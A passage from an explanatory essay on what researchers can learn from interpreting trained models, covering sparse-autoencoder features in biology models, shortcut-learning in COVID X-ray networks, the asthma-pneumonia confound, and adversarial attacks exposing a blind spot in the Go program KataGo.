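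They propose "mechanistic world models" with three kinds of parts. Variables describe the state of a system, mechanisms describe how variables change, and a structure specifies which mechanisms act on which variables in a particular system. For example, one mechanism for gravity could serve both a planet and its moon. Training would minimise a sum of three terms:

complexity of the variables and mechanisms + failure to reuse mechanisms across systems + prediction error

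No existing system does all of this. Posner and colleagues also accept that large predictive models might eventually develop such structure without special encouragement.

The orbit experiments partly support Posner and colleagues. Liu and colleagues obtained a precise representation of force by limiting the number of positions, and Lemos and colleagues obtained a formula by building in two of Newton's laws. But Vafa and colleagues' result is weaker support than Posner and colleagues suggest, since fine-tuning may have hidden some of what the model had learned.

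Modular addition is a counterexample to the strong form of the claim. Researchers found circles and trigonometry in the trained network that nobody had built into it. Weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, did add some pressure towards simplicity during training. The task was also unusually demanding in one respect, because a network that had only memorised the sums it had seen would fail on the others. Ordinary training may be enough where no easier method works on new cases, whereas for orbits, fitting an ellipse worked very well.

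Simplicity alone would not have solved the orbit problem, because an ellipse is simple too. The term for reuse is more promising, because an ellipse describes only one planet's path around one sun. A network that also had to predict double stars, passing comets and falling objects would need separate methods for them unless it learned a common force. Nobody has yet tested the full proposal on such a mixture.

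Training and later explanation also complement each other. Liu and colleagues needed probes to discover that their network represented a force, and Lemos and colleagues needed symbolic regression to get the formula. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) builds constraints into networks for modular addition so that they learn the general method without a long period of memorising first. These constraints draw on the circles that Nanda and colleagues found by examining a trained network. Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026) likewise treats constraining, building and interpreting models as steps in one programme.

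When the law is unknown, the hardest choice is which structure to encourage in the network. In the orbit experiments, the researchers could choose helpful assumptions because they already knew the law. If they didn't, they could train networks under several different assumptions, explain each network, and look for a situation where the explanations predict different outcomes. For example, an explanation based on elliptical orbits and one based on a force would predict different motion when a star passes nearby.

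## What has been extracted from models in biology and medicine

Biologists check an explanation against databases, new patients or laboratory experiments, because they rarely have the kind of known law that researchers had for orbits. The reported cases differ greatly in how thoroughly they were checked. In a rediscovery, the explanation matches something biologists already knew. A candidate is a pattern that nobody had described and that still needs testing. A confirmed result is a candidate that held up in measurements or experiments independent of the model.

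In each case, a simpler analysis of the same data might have led to the same finding. If so, the finding may still be true and useful, but it is weak evidence that the model contained knowledge people could not have obtained otherwise.

### Rediscoveries in protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict missing ones from the rest of the chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of ESM-2, one such model from Meta. Each of its six layers represents an amino acid with 320 numbers, which the autoencoders converted into about 10,000 features. Simon and Zou compared these features with 433 kinds of label in Swiss-Prot, an expert-maintained database. The labels mark parts of a protein such as binding sites and domains (sections that fold or work as a unit).

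Features were often much more specific than labels. One feature fired on just two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain. It was always right, but because the domains are hundreds of amino acids long, it found only 1.1% of the labelled ones. Simon and Zou therefore counted errors by amino acid and successes by domain:

precision = correct activations / all activations

recall = domains with at least one correct activation / all domains

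F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This raises the recombinase feature's recall from 0.011 to 1. A feature matched a label if its F1 was above 0.5 in two separate sets of proteins. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a label, covering up to 143 kinds of label, compared with at most 46 of the original 320 numbers. Those numbers are entries in the residual stream rather than neurons, so the comparison does not contradict Cammarata's claim that individual neurons are readable.

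When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's parameters and repeated the analysis, they found hundreds of features for single amino acids but none for the biological concepts. ESM-2 had therefore learned these concepts in training, whereas other researchers have found many readable features in untrained language models. Some features also affected ESM-2's predictions. Collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and strengthening a feature for this pattern at one glycine made ESM-2 more likely to predict glycine three positions further along.

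Some apparent mistakes turned out to be gaps in Swiss-Prot. One feature fires on a particular amino acid in the Nudix box, a short recurring pattern. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label, and the exception closely resembled the labelled examples around the activated position. InterPro, another database, already listed a Nudix motif there. Another feature identified a peptidase domain that was unlabelled in Swiss-Prot but recorded in other databases. The features could save curators work, but biologists had already found both patterns by comparing protein sequences. Simon and Zou also cite evidence that protein language models mainly store coevolutionary patterns, in which positions tend to change together as proteins evolve. Biologists modelled these patterns directly before such networks existed.

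*Nature Methods* has since published the work, and researchers have applied the approach to much larger models. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a protein model with 6 billion parameters. Anyone can download the model's feature activations for 6.8 billion proteins. The paper credits earlier work by Adams and colleagues with uncovering biological insights "beyond what the original model explicitly learned". Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) claim more modestly, in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, that the features can help generate hypotheses.

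### Turning descriptions into predictions

Sharkey and colleagues asked what people could learn about protein folding from structure predictors. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied features from one such model, the open-source Boltz-1. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature based on where it fired, such as on amino acids that bind zinc. Jedryszek and Crook turned each description into a prediction that data in Swiss-Prot, a protein database, could contradict.

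The test of the zinc feature used only histidines and cysteines, two amino acids that often bind zinc. If the feature's description is right, the histidines and cysteines that activate it should be at labelled zinc sites more often than histidines and cysteines in general. Comparing them with all amino acids would be too easy a test. Zinc sites contain many cysteines, so a feature that fired on every cysteine would pass it.

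Jedryszek and Crook began with 141 features that fire fairly rarely. In a separate test, a language model was given five protein fragments for each feature and had to identify the one that did not activate it. Seventeen features passed. All 17 descriptions named the right amino acid, which is unsurprising because it was highlighted for the model that wrote them. Of the 16 claims about context that the researchers could test, 11 held. One feature fires on the histidine in the HRD motif, a part of enzymes called kinases. It detected nine of the 23 HRD motifs in the data, and its activations were 114 times as concentrated on that histidine as expected from histidines in general.

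The extra step is worthwhile because, without it, the five plausible descriptions that failed would have passed as findings. Some of them may have failed only because the test had too little data to confirm a true claim. Jedryszek and Crook also found that the five-fragment test measured less than it seemed to. A simple rule that considered only which amino acids were highlighted was right in 36.3% of trials, compared with 34.3% for the language model and 20% for guessing. Sixteen of the 17 features would have passed using the rule alone.

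Their results also complicate the advice to prefer features that reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder. Four zinc features and the HRD feature had some of the best-supported descriptions, but all five fell below the cutoff for stability between runs.

Biologists already knew these motifs well, and the study did not test whether Boltz-1 uses the features to predict structures. The study provides a good way to check a description against existing knowledge, but it has so far produced no new knowledge about folding. A description of something new would have no label in Swiss-Prot, and testing it could require laboratory work.

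### A virus detector in a genome model

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduces a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. Its developers found an autoencoder feature that fires on prophages, which are viral DNA integrated into a bacterium's genome, and on spacers, the snippets of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as part of their CRISPR defence. The feature kept firing when the developers scrambled the spacers. They took this as evidence that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not simply memorised viral sequences. But it also means that the feature can fire on non-viral DNA in the right surroundings.

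*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages, scoring each method with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The feature scored 0.636, and a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680. geNomad, an existing tool that combines searches for known viral genes with a neural network, scored highest, at 0.794. The feature fired cleanly on prophages in some genomes but was noisy or fired in the wrong places in others.

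Training gave Evo 2 useful information, since a linear probe distinguished fragments of viral DNA from bacterial DNA with a score of 0.974, compared with 0.704 for the same network before training. But as with the randomised BERT, a probe can do well even on a network that has learned nothing.

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for prophages missing from the published lists. They pooled the predictions of 17 versions of their genome models and found 305 candidate regions, which they reviewed by hand. They judged 22 to be likely viruses and 92 to be possibly viruses. Many of the others were different kinds of mobile DNA. The search used only the models' predictions, not explanations of how the models made them, much as Go players learned by watching programs play.

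### Rediscovering markings on butterflies

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoder features with simpler methods. They first tried to recover labelled objects, such as people and toilets, from a general image model without using the labels. Autoencoders had a mean average precision of 0.224, compared with 0.093 for principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation. Clustering similar image patches scored even lower, though it did slightly better than the autoencoder on another measure.

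They then looked for markings that distinguish subspecies of *Heliconius* butterflies that mimic one another. For each feature they calculated

selectivity = 2 × |U/(n₁n₂) − 0.5|

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of photographs of each subspecies, and U is the number of pairs, one photograph from each subspecies, in which the photograph of the first subspecies activates the feature more strongly. Selectivity is 1 if this happens in every pair or in none, and 0 if it happens in half of them. The method consistently gave high ranks to features for markings that experts already use. Beattie and colleagues leave the search for unknown markings to future work.

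### Genes that vary together and genes that control each other

Most cells in a body contain the same genes but use them to different degrees. Geneformer and scGPT are models that were each trained on measurements of gene activity in about 30 million individual cells. These measurements show which genes are co-expressed, meaning their activity rises and falls together. They do not directly show regulation, in which one gene changes the activity of another.

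Suppose gene A makes a transcription factor, a protein that controls the activity of other genes, and this one switches on B and C. In ordinary cells all three genes vary together. Suppressing one gene at a time shows which controls which:

| Gene suppressed | Activity of A | Activity of B | Activity of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | High | High |
| A | Low | Low | Low |
| B | High | Low | High |

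A model that has learned only co-expression might predict that suppressing B would lower C. Someone looking for a drug target would then choose the wrong gene.

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained autoencoders on Geneformer and scGPT and obtained more than 107,000 features. Kendiukhov then checked whether the 20 genes with the strongest average activation for each feature overlapped with known gene groups in five databases. Depending on the layer, 45–59% of Geneformer's features and 29–34% of scGPT's had at least one significant match. One feature grouped genes involved in cell division, and another grouped genes for copying and repairing DNA. Switching off a Geneformer feature typically disturbed predictions for genes in the matching group 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes.

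To look for regulation, Kendiukhov used data from cells in which researchers had suppressed one gene at a time. The test covered 100 suppressed genes, including 48 that code for transcription factors with known targets. For 92 of the 100 genes, suppression changed at least one Geneformer feature. But the affected features matched the known targets for only three of the 48 transcription factors.

The problem might have been the autoencoder's training data, which came from a single cancer cell line. Kendiukhov therefore trained another autoencoder on data that also included immune, kidney and lung cells. The number of successes rose from three to five, but the five included none of the original three. If the new autoencoder had recovered more of the regulatory information in Geneformer, we would expect it to repeat the earlier successes, so both results look more like chance.

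Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer rather than the method. The second autoencoder rules out one alternative explanation, but others remain. The database of known targets is far from complete, and suppressing a gene changed only 2.5 features on average, which leaves few chances to find a match. An earlier companion study does support the conclusion. It looked for regulation in both models' attention scores, which determine how information moves between genes, and found that simple measurements of individual genes did better than the scores did.

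Biologists can calculate co-expression directly from the same data, so the atlas should be compared with that simpler analysis. Kendiukhov reports that 99.8% of Geneformer's features did not align with any of the 50 main directions of variation in its activations. This is not strong evidence that simpler methods would have missed those features. The features are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each direction could align closely enough with only about two of them. Even if all 50 directions did, about 98% of the 4,608 features in a layer would still be unaligned. The figure also describes Geneformer's activations, not the original measurements, so it does not show which gene groups ordinary co-expression analysis would have found.

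### Candidates from unlabelled features

Fewer than 20% of the ESM-2 features matched a Swiss-Prot label, so any unknown biology the model has learned may be among the rest. One feature activates near the sites where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Only one of these proteins had labelled binding sites, and they were right next to the activated positions. Simon and Zou used the feature to suggest where the sites are in the other proteins, but say that validating these suggestions needs further work.

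*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) describes a protein model that researchers trained to predict the melting temperature of nanobodies. These are small antibody fragments, and those that withstand heat are easier to use as drugs. The researchers looked for autoencoder features associated with high melting temperatures. Some features fired on amino acids and chemical bonds already known to make nanobodies stable, while others fired on amino acids that nobody had linked to stability.

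A laboratory can easily test these new candidates by replacing one of the amino acids and measuring the melting temperature again. The known results give some reason to expect that tests will confirm the new ones, though the method may be better at finding strong, familiar effects than weak, unfamiliar ones. A simpler approach would be to compare the amino acids at each position in heat-stable and less stable nanobodies. If that produced the same list, the protein model would have added little.

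### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on DNA from cells and blood. The data included methylation, chemical tags on DNA that affect which genes a cell uses. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes using Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. The training data for the Alzheimer's classifier came from the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

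Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* explains what the classifier relied on. Probes could read the methylation and length of a DNA fragment from Pleiades' activations. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder and an attribution method to find which features mattered for the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

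They then tested the idea without using Pleiades to make the predictions. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They selected measurements on each of 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the 11 chosen at least 90 times. They then tested a logistic regression using these 11 on 25 people from another study. For comparison, they applied the same procedure to methylation and to estimates of which cells the DNA came from.

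The results below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Measurements used | AUROC in the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

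Fragment length probably predicts the disease better than chance, but with so few people its interval overlaps widely with the other two. Goodfire says that length may reflect the disease or how researchers collected the data. For instance, the Alzheimer's patients' blood might have waited longer before processing. The test on new people helps separate these explanations, because the two studies differed in their participants' ages, their method of diagnosis and possibly their handling of samples. An artefact found only in the first study should not have predicted the disease in the second, but the test can't rule out an artefact common to both.

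The combined classifier did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease (AUROC 0.51), which is some evidence that it does not simply detect dying brain cells of any kind. Fragment length is therefore a partly tested candidate, and larger studies are under way. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls the fragment-length result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt. That description seems premature for a result tested on 25 people.

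A simpler analysis could probably have found the fragment-length signal too. Cancer researchers already use fragment length to detect tumours, and the final classifier works from ordinary measurements of blood samples. A team that had thought to include length from the start could have built much the same classifier without Pleiades. The explanation gave researchers a reason to look at length. Goodfire fairly describes this as "hypothesis triage", which is still useful because researchers cannot follow up every possible signal. Researchers could measure its value by running the same selection procedure on every standard measurement of DNA in blood and checking whether length ranks first without guidance from a model.

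### An antibiotic class confirmed in mice

The strongest case in biology is *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (Wong et al., 2024). Wong and colleagues tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory for antibiotic activity and for toxicity to human cells. As *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* describes, they used the results to train graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and then used the networks to make predictions for 12,076,365 more compounds.

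Wong and colleagues then searched for the part of each promising molecule that accounted for its prediction. The search removes pieces of the molecule, and the network scores what is left. A small remaining piece that still scores high for antibiotic activity serves as the explanation. Promising compounds that share such a piece may belong to the same chemical class.

*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* reports that this led to a new structural class of compounds that acts against MRSA and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, two kinds of bacteria that resist common antibiotics. These compounds also worked in infected mice. This is a confirmed result because whether a compound kills bacteria doesn't depend on what the network computes. However, many drugs that work in mice fail in people.

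The review presents Wong and colleagues' study as an advance over halicin, an antibiotic that an earlier network had identified without an explanation. But halicin shows that researchers can find a new antibiotic from a network's predictions alone. The explanations in the newer study helped by pointing to a whole class of compounds, which gives chemists a common structure to vary and improve, but they do not show how the compounds kill bacteria. Researchers could also search for pieces shared by the active compounds among the original 39,312 without training a network. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of laboratory tests and count the new classes each found.

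### Sex differences in the retina

Eye doctors normally see no difference between photographs of men's and women's retinas. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network that could tell them apart. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that the study used 175,825 photographs and that the network had an AUROC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%, which fell to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. The network detected something that people had overlooked, even if part of it was specific to the original photographs.

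Explanations of networks that predict sex from retinal photographs did not immediately reveal what the networks had detected. Korot and colleagues' analysis highlighted the fovea, the area of sharpest vision, while a similar study by another group highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Both areas may differ between the sexes, or the two networks may have learned different cues. A doctor shown a highlighted area would also still not know what to look for there.

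Delavari and colleagues went further in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023). They trained their own network, studied its saliency maps and wrote down 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's retinas differ. They then measured these properties in a new set of photographs and found significant differences in nine. When they tested those nine on another new set, five held up. In men, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

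These measurements do not depend on the network, so the differences are confirmed associations. A false hypothesis has about a one in 400 chance of passing two independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, so luck is a poor explanation for five successes out of 14. The five are not separate discoveries, however, because longer vessels tend to have more branches and cover more area. The results also do not explain why the differences exist. The pancreas study that Oh discusses reached a similar stage.

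Researchers with software for measuring blood vessels could have compared men and women without a network, but they had little reason to before networks showed there was a difference to find. Much of the credit therefore belongs to the networks' accuracy, which anyone could see without an explanation. The saliency maps then helped researchers narrow a very open question to 14 testable hypotheses. It would be useful to know how many of 14 hypotheses from eye doctors who had not seen the maps would have passed the same tests.

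### A cue that researchers could not find

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' recorded race from chest X-rays and other scans. The networks were highly accurate, including on images from other hospitals, although radiologists cannot normally identify race from such scans. The researchers then tried to find out how the networks did it.

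The researchers tested the obvious explanations, including body mass index, breast density and the diseases each patient had, but none predicted race nearly as well as the images did. They also blurred the images, removed coarse or fine detail and covered up parts of them. With some filters, a person could hardly tell that the picture was an X-ray. The networks could still predict race from many of the altered images, and no single region or level of detail accounted for their success.

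This case meets the early conditions of the extraction view better than most of the successful cases do. The networks outperformed people, and their advantage persisted at other hospitals. But the researchers did not get a cue from the explanations that they could describe and measure, whereas Delavari and colleagues could measure blood vessels. The networks may have combined many weak cues spread across the image, like the sum of 20,000 features that one commenter imagined for Go.

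The cue may lie outside the patients' bodies. William Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, later found that the way hospitals take and process X-rays affects these predictions. If people of different races tend to go to different hospitals, or have their X-rays taken under different conditions, part of what the networks learned may concern the health system. That would still be knowledge about the world, but a researcher who looked only at patients' anatomy would miss it.

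## Cases where high performance hid a shortcut or a blind spot

People who hold the extraction view infer a model's knowledge from its performance. Researchers have examined a few high-performing models closely enough to find out what their performance depended on. In some cases, a reader who trusted a faithful explanation of the model would have come to believe something false.

### X-ray networks that recognised where an image came from

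In 2020, many research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) investigated whether such networks had learned to recognize the disease. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, developers had mostly published instructions for building their networks rather than the trained networks. The team therefore built a typical network and trained hundreds of variations on it.

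They also copied the usual training data. The negative images were 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. The positive images were 408 X-rays that an online repository had gathered from figures in scientific papers and other web sources. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore also separated positive from negative images, so a network could score well by recognising which collection an image came from.

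For comparison, DeGrave and colleagues assembled a second dataset from one region of Spain and expected it to contain fewer shortcuts. The negative images came from a hospital in Valencia, and the positive images came from several hospitals in the same regional system at a different time.

Networks trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.995 on new images from the same dataset, but only 0.70 on images from the other. For networks trained on the other dataset, the average fell from 0.992 to 0.76. Guessing would give 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks did no better at new hospitals. The gap also remained when Spanish images counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

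The high scores could have raised suspicion earlier. The Spanish patients were diagnosed by laboratory tests, and some infected people may have had no visible signs in their lungs. If so, a network that used only the lungs could hardly have scored 0.992. But someone who believed that networks detect more than radiologists do could have taken the score as confirmation.

DeGrave and colleagues then made saliency maps by comparing each image with many reference images, which makes the result depend less on any one reference. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the collections. Other maps highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart.

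To check whether the markers really affected the predictions, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. They measured the network's output in log odds, which convert to a probability as follows:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

| Image | Marker | Log odds of COVID-19 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Its own | −13.86 | About 1 in a million |
| Negative | From the positive image | −0.01 | 49.8% |
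| Positive | Its own | 10.00 | 99.995% |
| Positive | From the negative image | 4.37 | 98.8% |

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score more than swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. The network still classified the positive image as positive after the marker swap, so it must also have used other evidence. Some of that evidence was the patient's position. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in positive images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose more than 600-fold.

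They also trained a different kind of network to make negative images resemble positive ones, and the reverse. It changed the brightness of the lungs, as disease would, but often added or removed markers as well. The images therefore contained both genuine signs of disease and shortcuts that a network could learn.

The swap test confirmed that the saliency maps were faithful about the markers, which are printed letters and obviously not symptoms. The maps also highlighted the diaphragm and the heart, and a lung disease could conceivably change how those look. DeGrave and colleagues attributed these highlights to differences in how patients were positioned and X-rays were taken in the two collections. Nobody could have learned this from the maps alone. Radiologists don't routinely check the diaphragm or the heart for COVID-19, and a reader who assumed that the highlights marked real signs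 of the disease might have concluded that they should.

The researchers were already suspicious of the data before they used any explanation tools, according to an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). Janizek said that a network might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that its problems become clear only across many images. DeGrave thought it safe to assume that hospitals rarely or never used such networks to treat patients.

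Even the scores at new hospitals may overstate how well the networks detected the disease. As Oh and Jin argue, testing on new data cannot expose a shortcut that holds everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at unfamiliar hospitals too, so a COVID-19 network could use either as a shortcut there. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from detecting the disease.

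Later researchers have looked for shortcuts in the data before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each look for one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, other networks could use that property as a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a popular public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. It can find only shortcuts that someone has thought to look for.

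*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that shortcut learning is not limited to COVID-19 or certain network designs, and that adding data does not necessarily help. The point about data is a concern for foundation models, because their developers rely on very large datasets. For example, the link Goodfire reported between fragment length and Alzheimer's disease could still be a shortcut.

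### Why asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients

Bad data collection caused much of the trouble with the X-ray networks, but a model can also mislead when its training data are accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

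Another system in the project learned rules that people could read, though it was less accurate than the neural network. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

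Some invented numbers show why the rule was dangerous. Suppose that without intensive care, pneumonia would kill 20% of patients with asthma and 10% of other patients, and that intensive care cuts the death rate for patients with asthma to 5%. If every patient with asthma gets intensive care, the records will show that 5% of patients with asthma died and 10% of the others. A model trained on these records would predict deaths accurately as long as hospitals kept the same policy. But if doctors used it to decide whom to send home, they would choose the patients with asthma, whose risk of death would rise from 5% to 20%.

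The rule was part of the model itself, not a product of an unfaithful explanation. A reader who assumed that the model knew better than doctors would have concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia, while one who knew that asthma patients had received intensive care could have learned that the treatment was very effective. The model could not have supplied this fact, because the 46 recorded features in the pneumonia dataset that Caruana and colleagues analyse do not include whether a patient went to intensive care.

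The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected the network for asthma, but they worried that it had learned similar patterns they did not know about. For example, pregnant women might also receive more aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could fix this by changing a single number.

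Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a newer kind of model that is both accurate and readable. It gives each feature its own curve, adds a few terms for pairs of features, and sums them:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, xⱼ is the value of one feature, such as age, and fⱼ is the curve that turns it into a risk score. The terms fᵢⱼ do the same for pairs of features. On data from 14,199 patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.858, slightly higher than a random forest's 0.846.

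The new model learned the asthma pattern again. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but said this needed investigation. The curve for age had small jumps at 67 and 86. They suggested that retirement might affect access to care, that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, or that the second jump might be an artefact of the model. They could not tell from the curves alone whether any of these explanations was correct.

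### The blind spot of a superhuman Go program

Neither study compared its models with doctors, so a defender of the extraction view could say that the models never showed the superior performance the view requires. That defence does not apply to KataGo, a freely available Go program that is far stronger than any person. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it uses its network to search possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount of search in "visits".

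In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query that copy's network to predict its replies. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers blocked this trick, the adversary found a more serious weakness.

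In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically over 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games in one test. With 4,096 visits per move, more than enough to play at a superhuman level, it lost 97.3% of games. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72%.

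Amateurs beat the adversary at Go, but people can copy its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of its games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Others have since used similar attacks against several other top programs.

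In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with rings. This soon protected KataGo against the original adversary, but further training let the adversary win again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two more defences. One trained the attacker and the defender in turn for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table gives the results of ring attacks adapted to each program.

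| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

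The rows are not a strict ranking, because the researchers used different amounts of computing power for each attack. Defence seems to make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that the attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But no defence eliminated the weakness. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. An attack based on it won 91% of games at 512 visits.

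The failed defences suggest that KataGo lacks a concept that people have. The attacks use rings of different sizes, in different places and with different stones inside them. These differences are subtle to people, who find every version about equally easy to defend against. The program could learn to handle the rings in its training games and still fail on slightly different ones. Tseng and colleagues conclude that such programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn.

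Researchers still don't know exactly why. KataGo's developer suggested that its type of network checks whether a group is safe using a local method that fails for larger groups. The vision transformer result counts against blaming the network type, and Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is training by self-play. A program that only plays against itself may never face an opponent that exploits its mistake.

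The newest version they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results do not show how vulnerable current versions are. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that the champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the top programs by deliberately playing messy, stupid-looking moves, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start. His remark fits the earlier experiments but was not a test. In ordinary play, KataGo is still stronger than people. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a two-stone head start when he beat it 2–1 in July 2026.

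### Better on average and right in every case

On average, KataGo judges the positions that come up in normal games better than people do, but it gets some positions badly wrong that an amateur would judge correctly. Those positions are so rare in normal games that they hardly affect its average, so we can't tell from a high average whether they exist.

This difference matters to anyone who wants to learn from a model, because people have most to learn where the model disagrees with them. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of yes-or-no cases and doctors about 10%. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree on 15% of cases, and the doctors are right in a third of those. If the doctors also make every mistake the model makes, they disagree on only 5% of cases, and the model is right in all of those. A model with half the doctors' error rate could therefore be wrong in up to a third of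 the cases where its answers appear to reflect knowledge they lack.

This calculation assumes that the new cases resemble those used to measure the error rates. The model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to unusual cases, such as a ring in Go or a patient with asthma sent home.

The blind spot does not discredit everything that players have learned from Go programs. The corner sequences that players have reconsidered come up constantly, and a program that misjudged them would lose many of its training games. But even a perfectly faithful explanation of how KataGo judges whether a large group is safe would have described a method that fails on rings.

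### What people had to know to find the faults

Defenders of interpretability can fairly reply that it helped expose two of these faults. The drop in performance at new hospitals revealed a problem with the X-ray networks, and the saliency maps suggested which parts of the image to test. In the pneumonia project, researchers noticed the asthma pattern because one system represented it as an explicit rule. The more accurate neural network could have learned the same pattern without researchers noticing.

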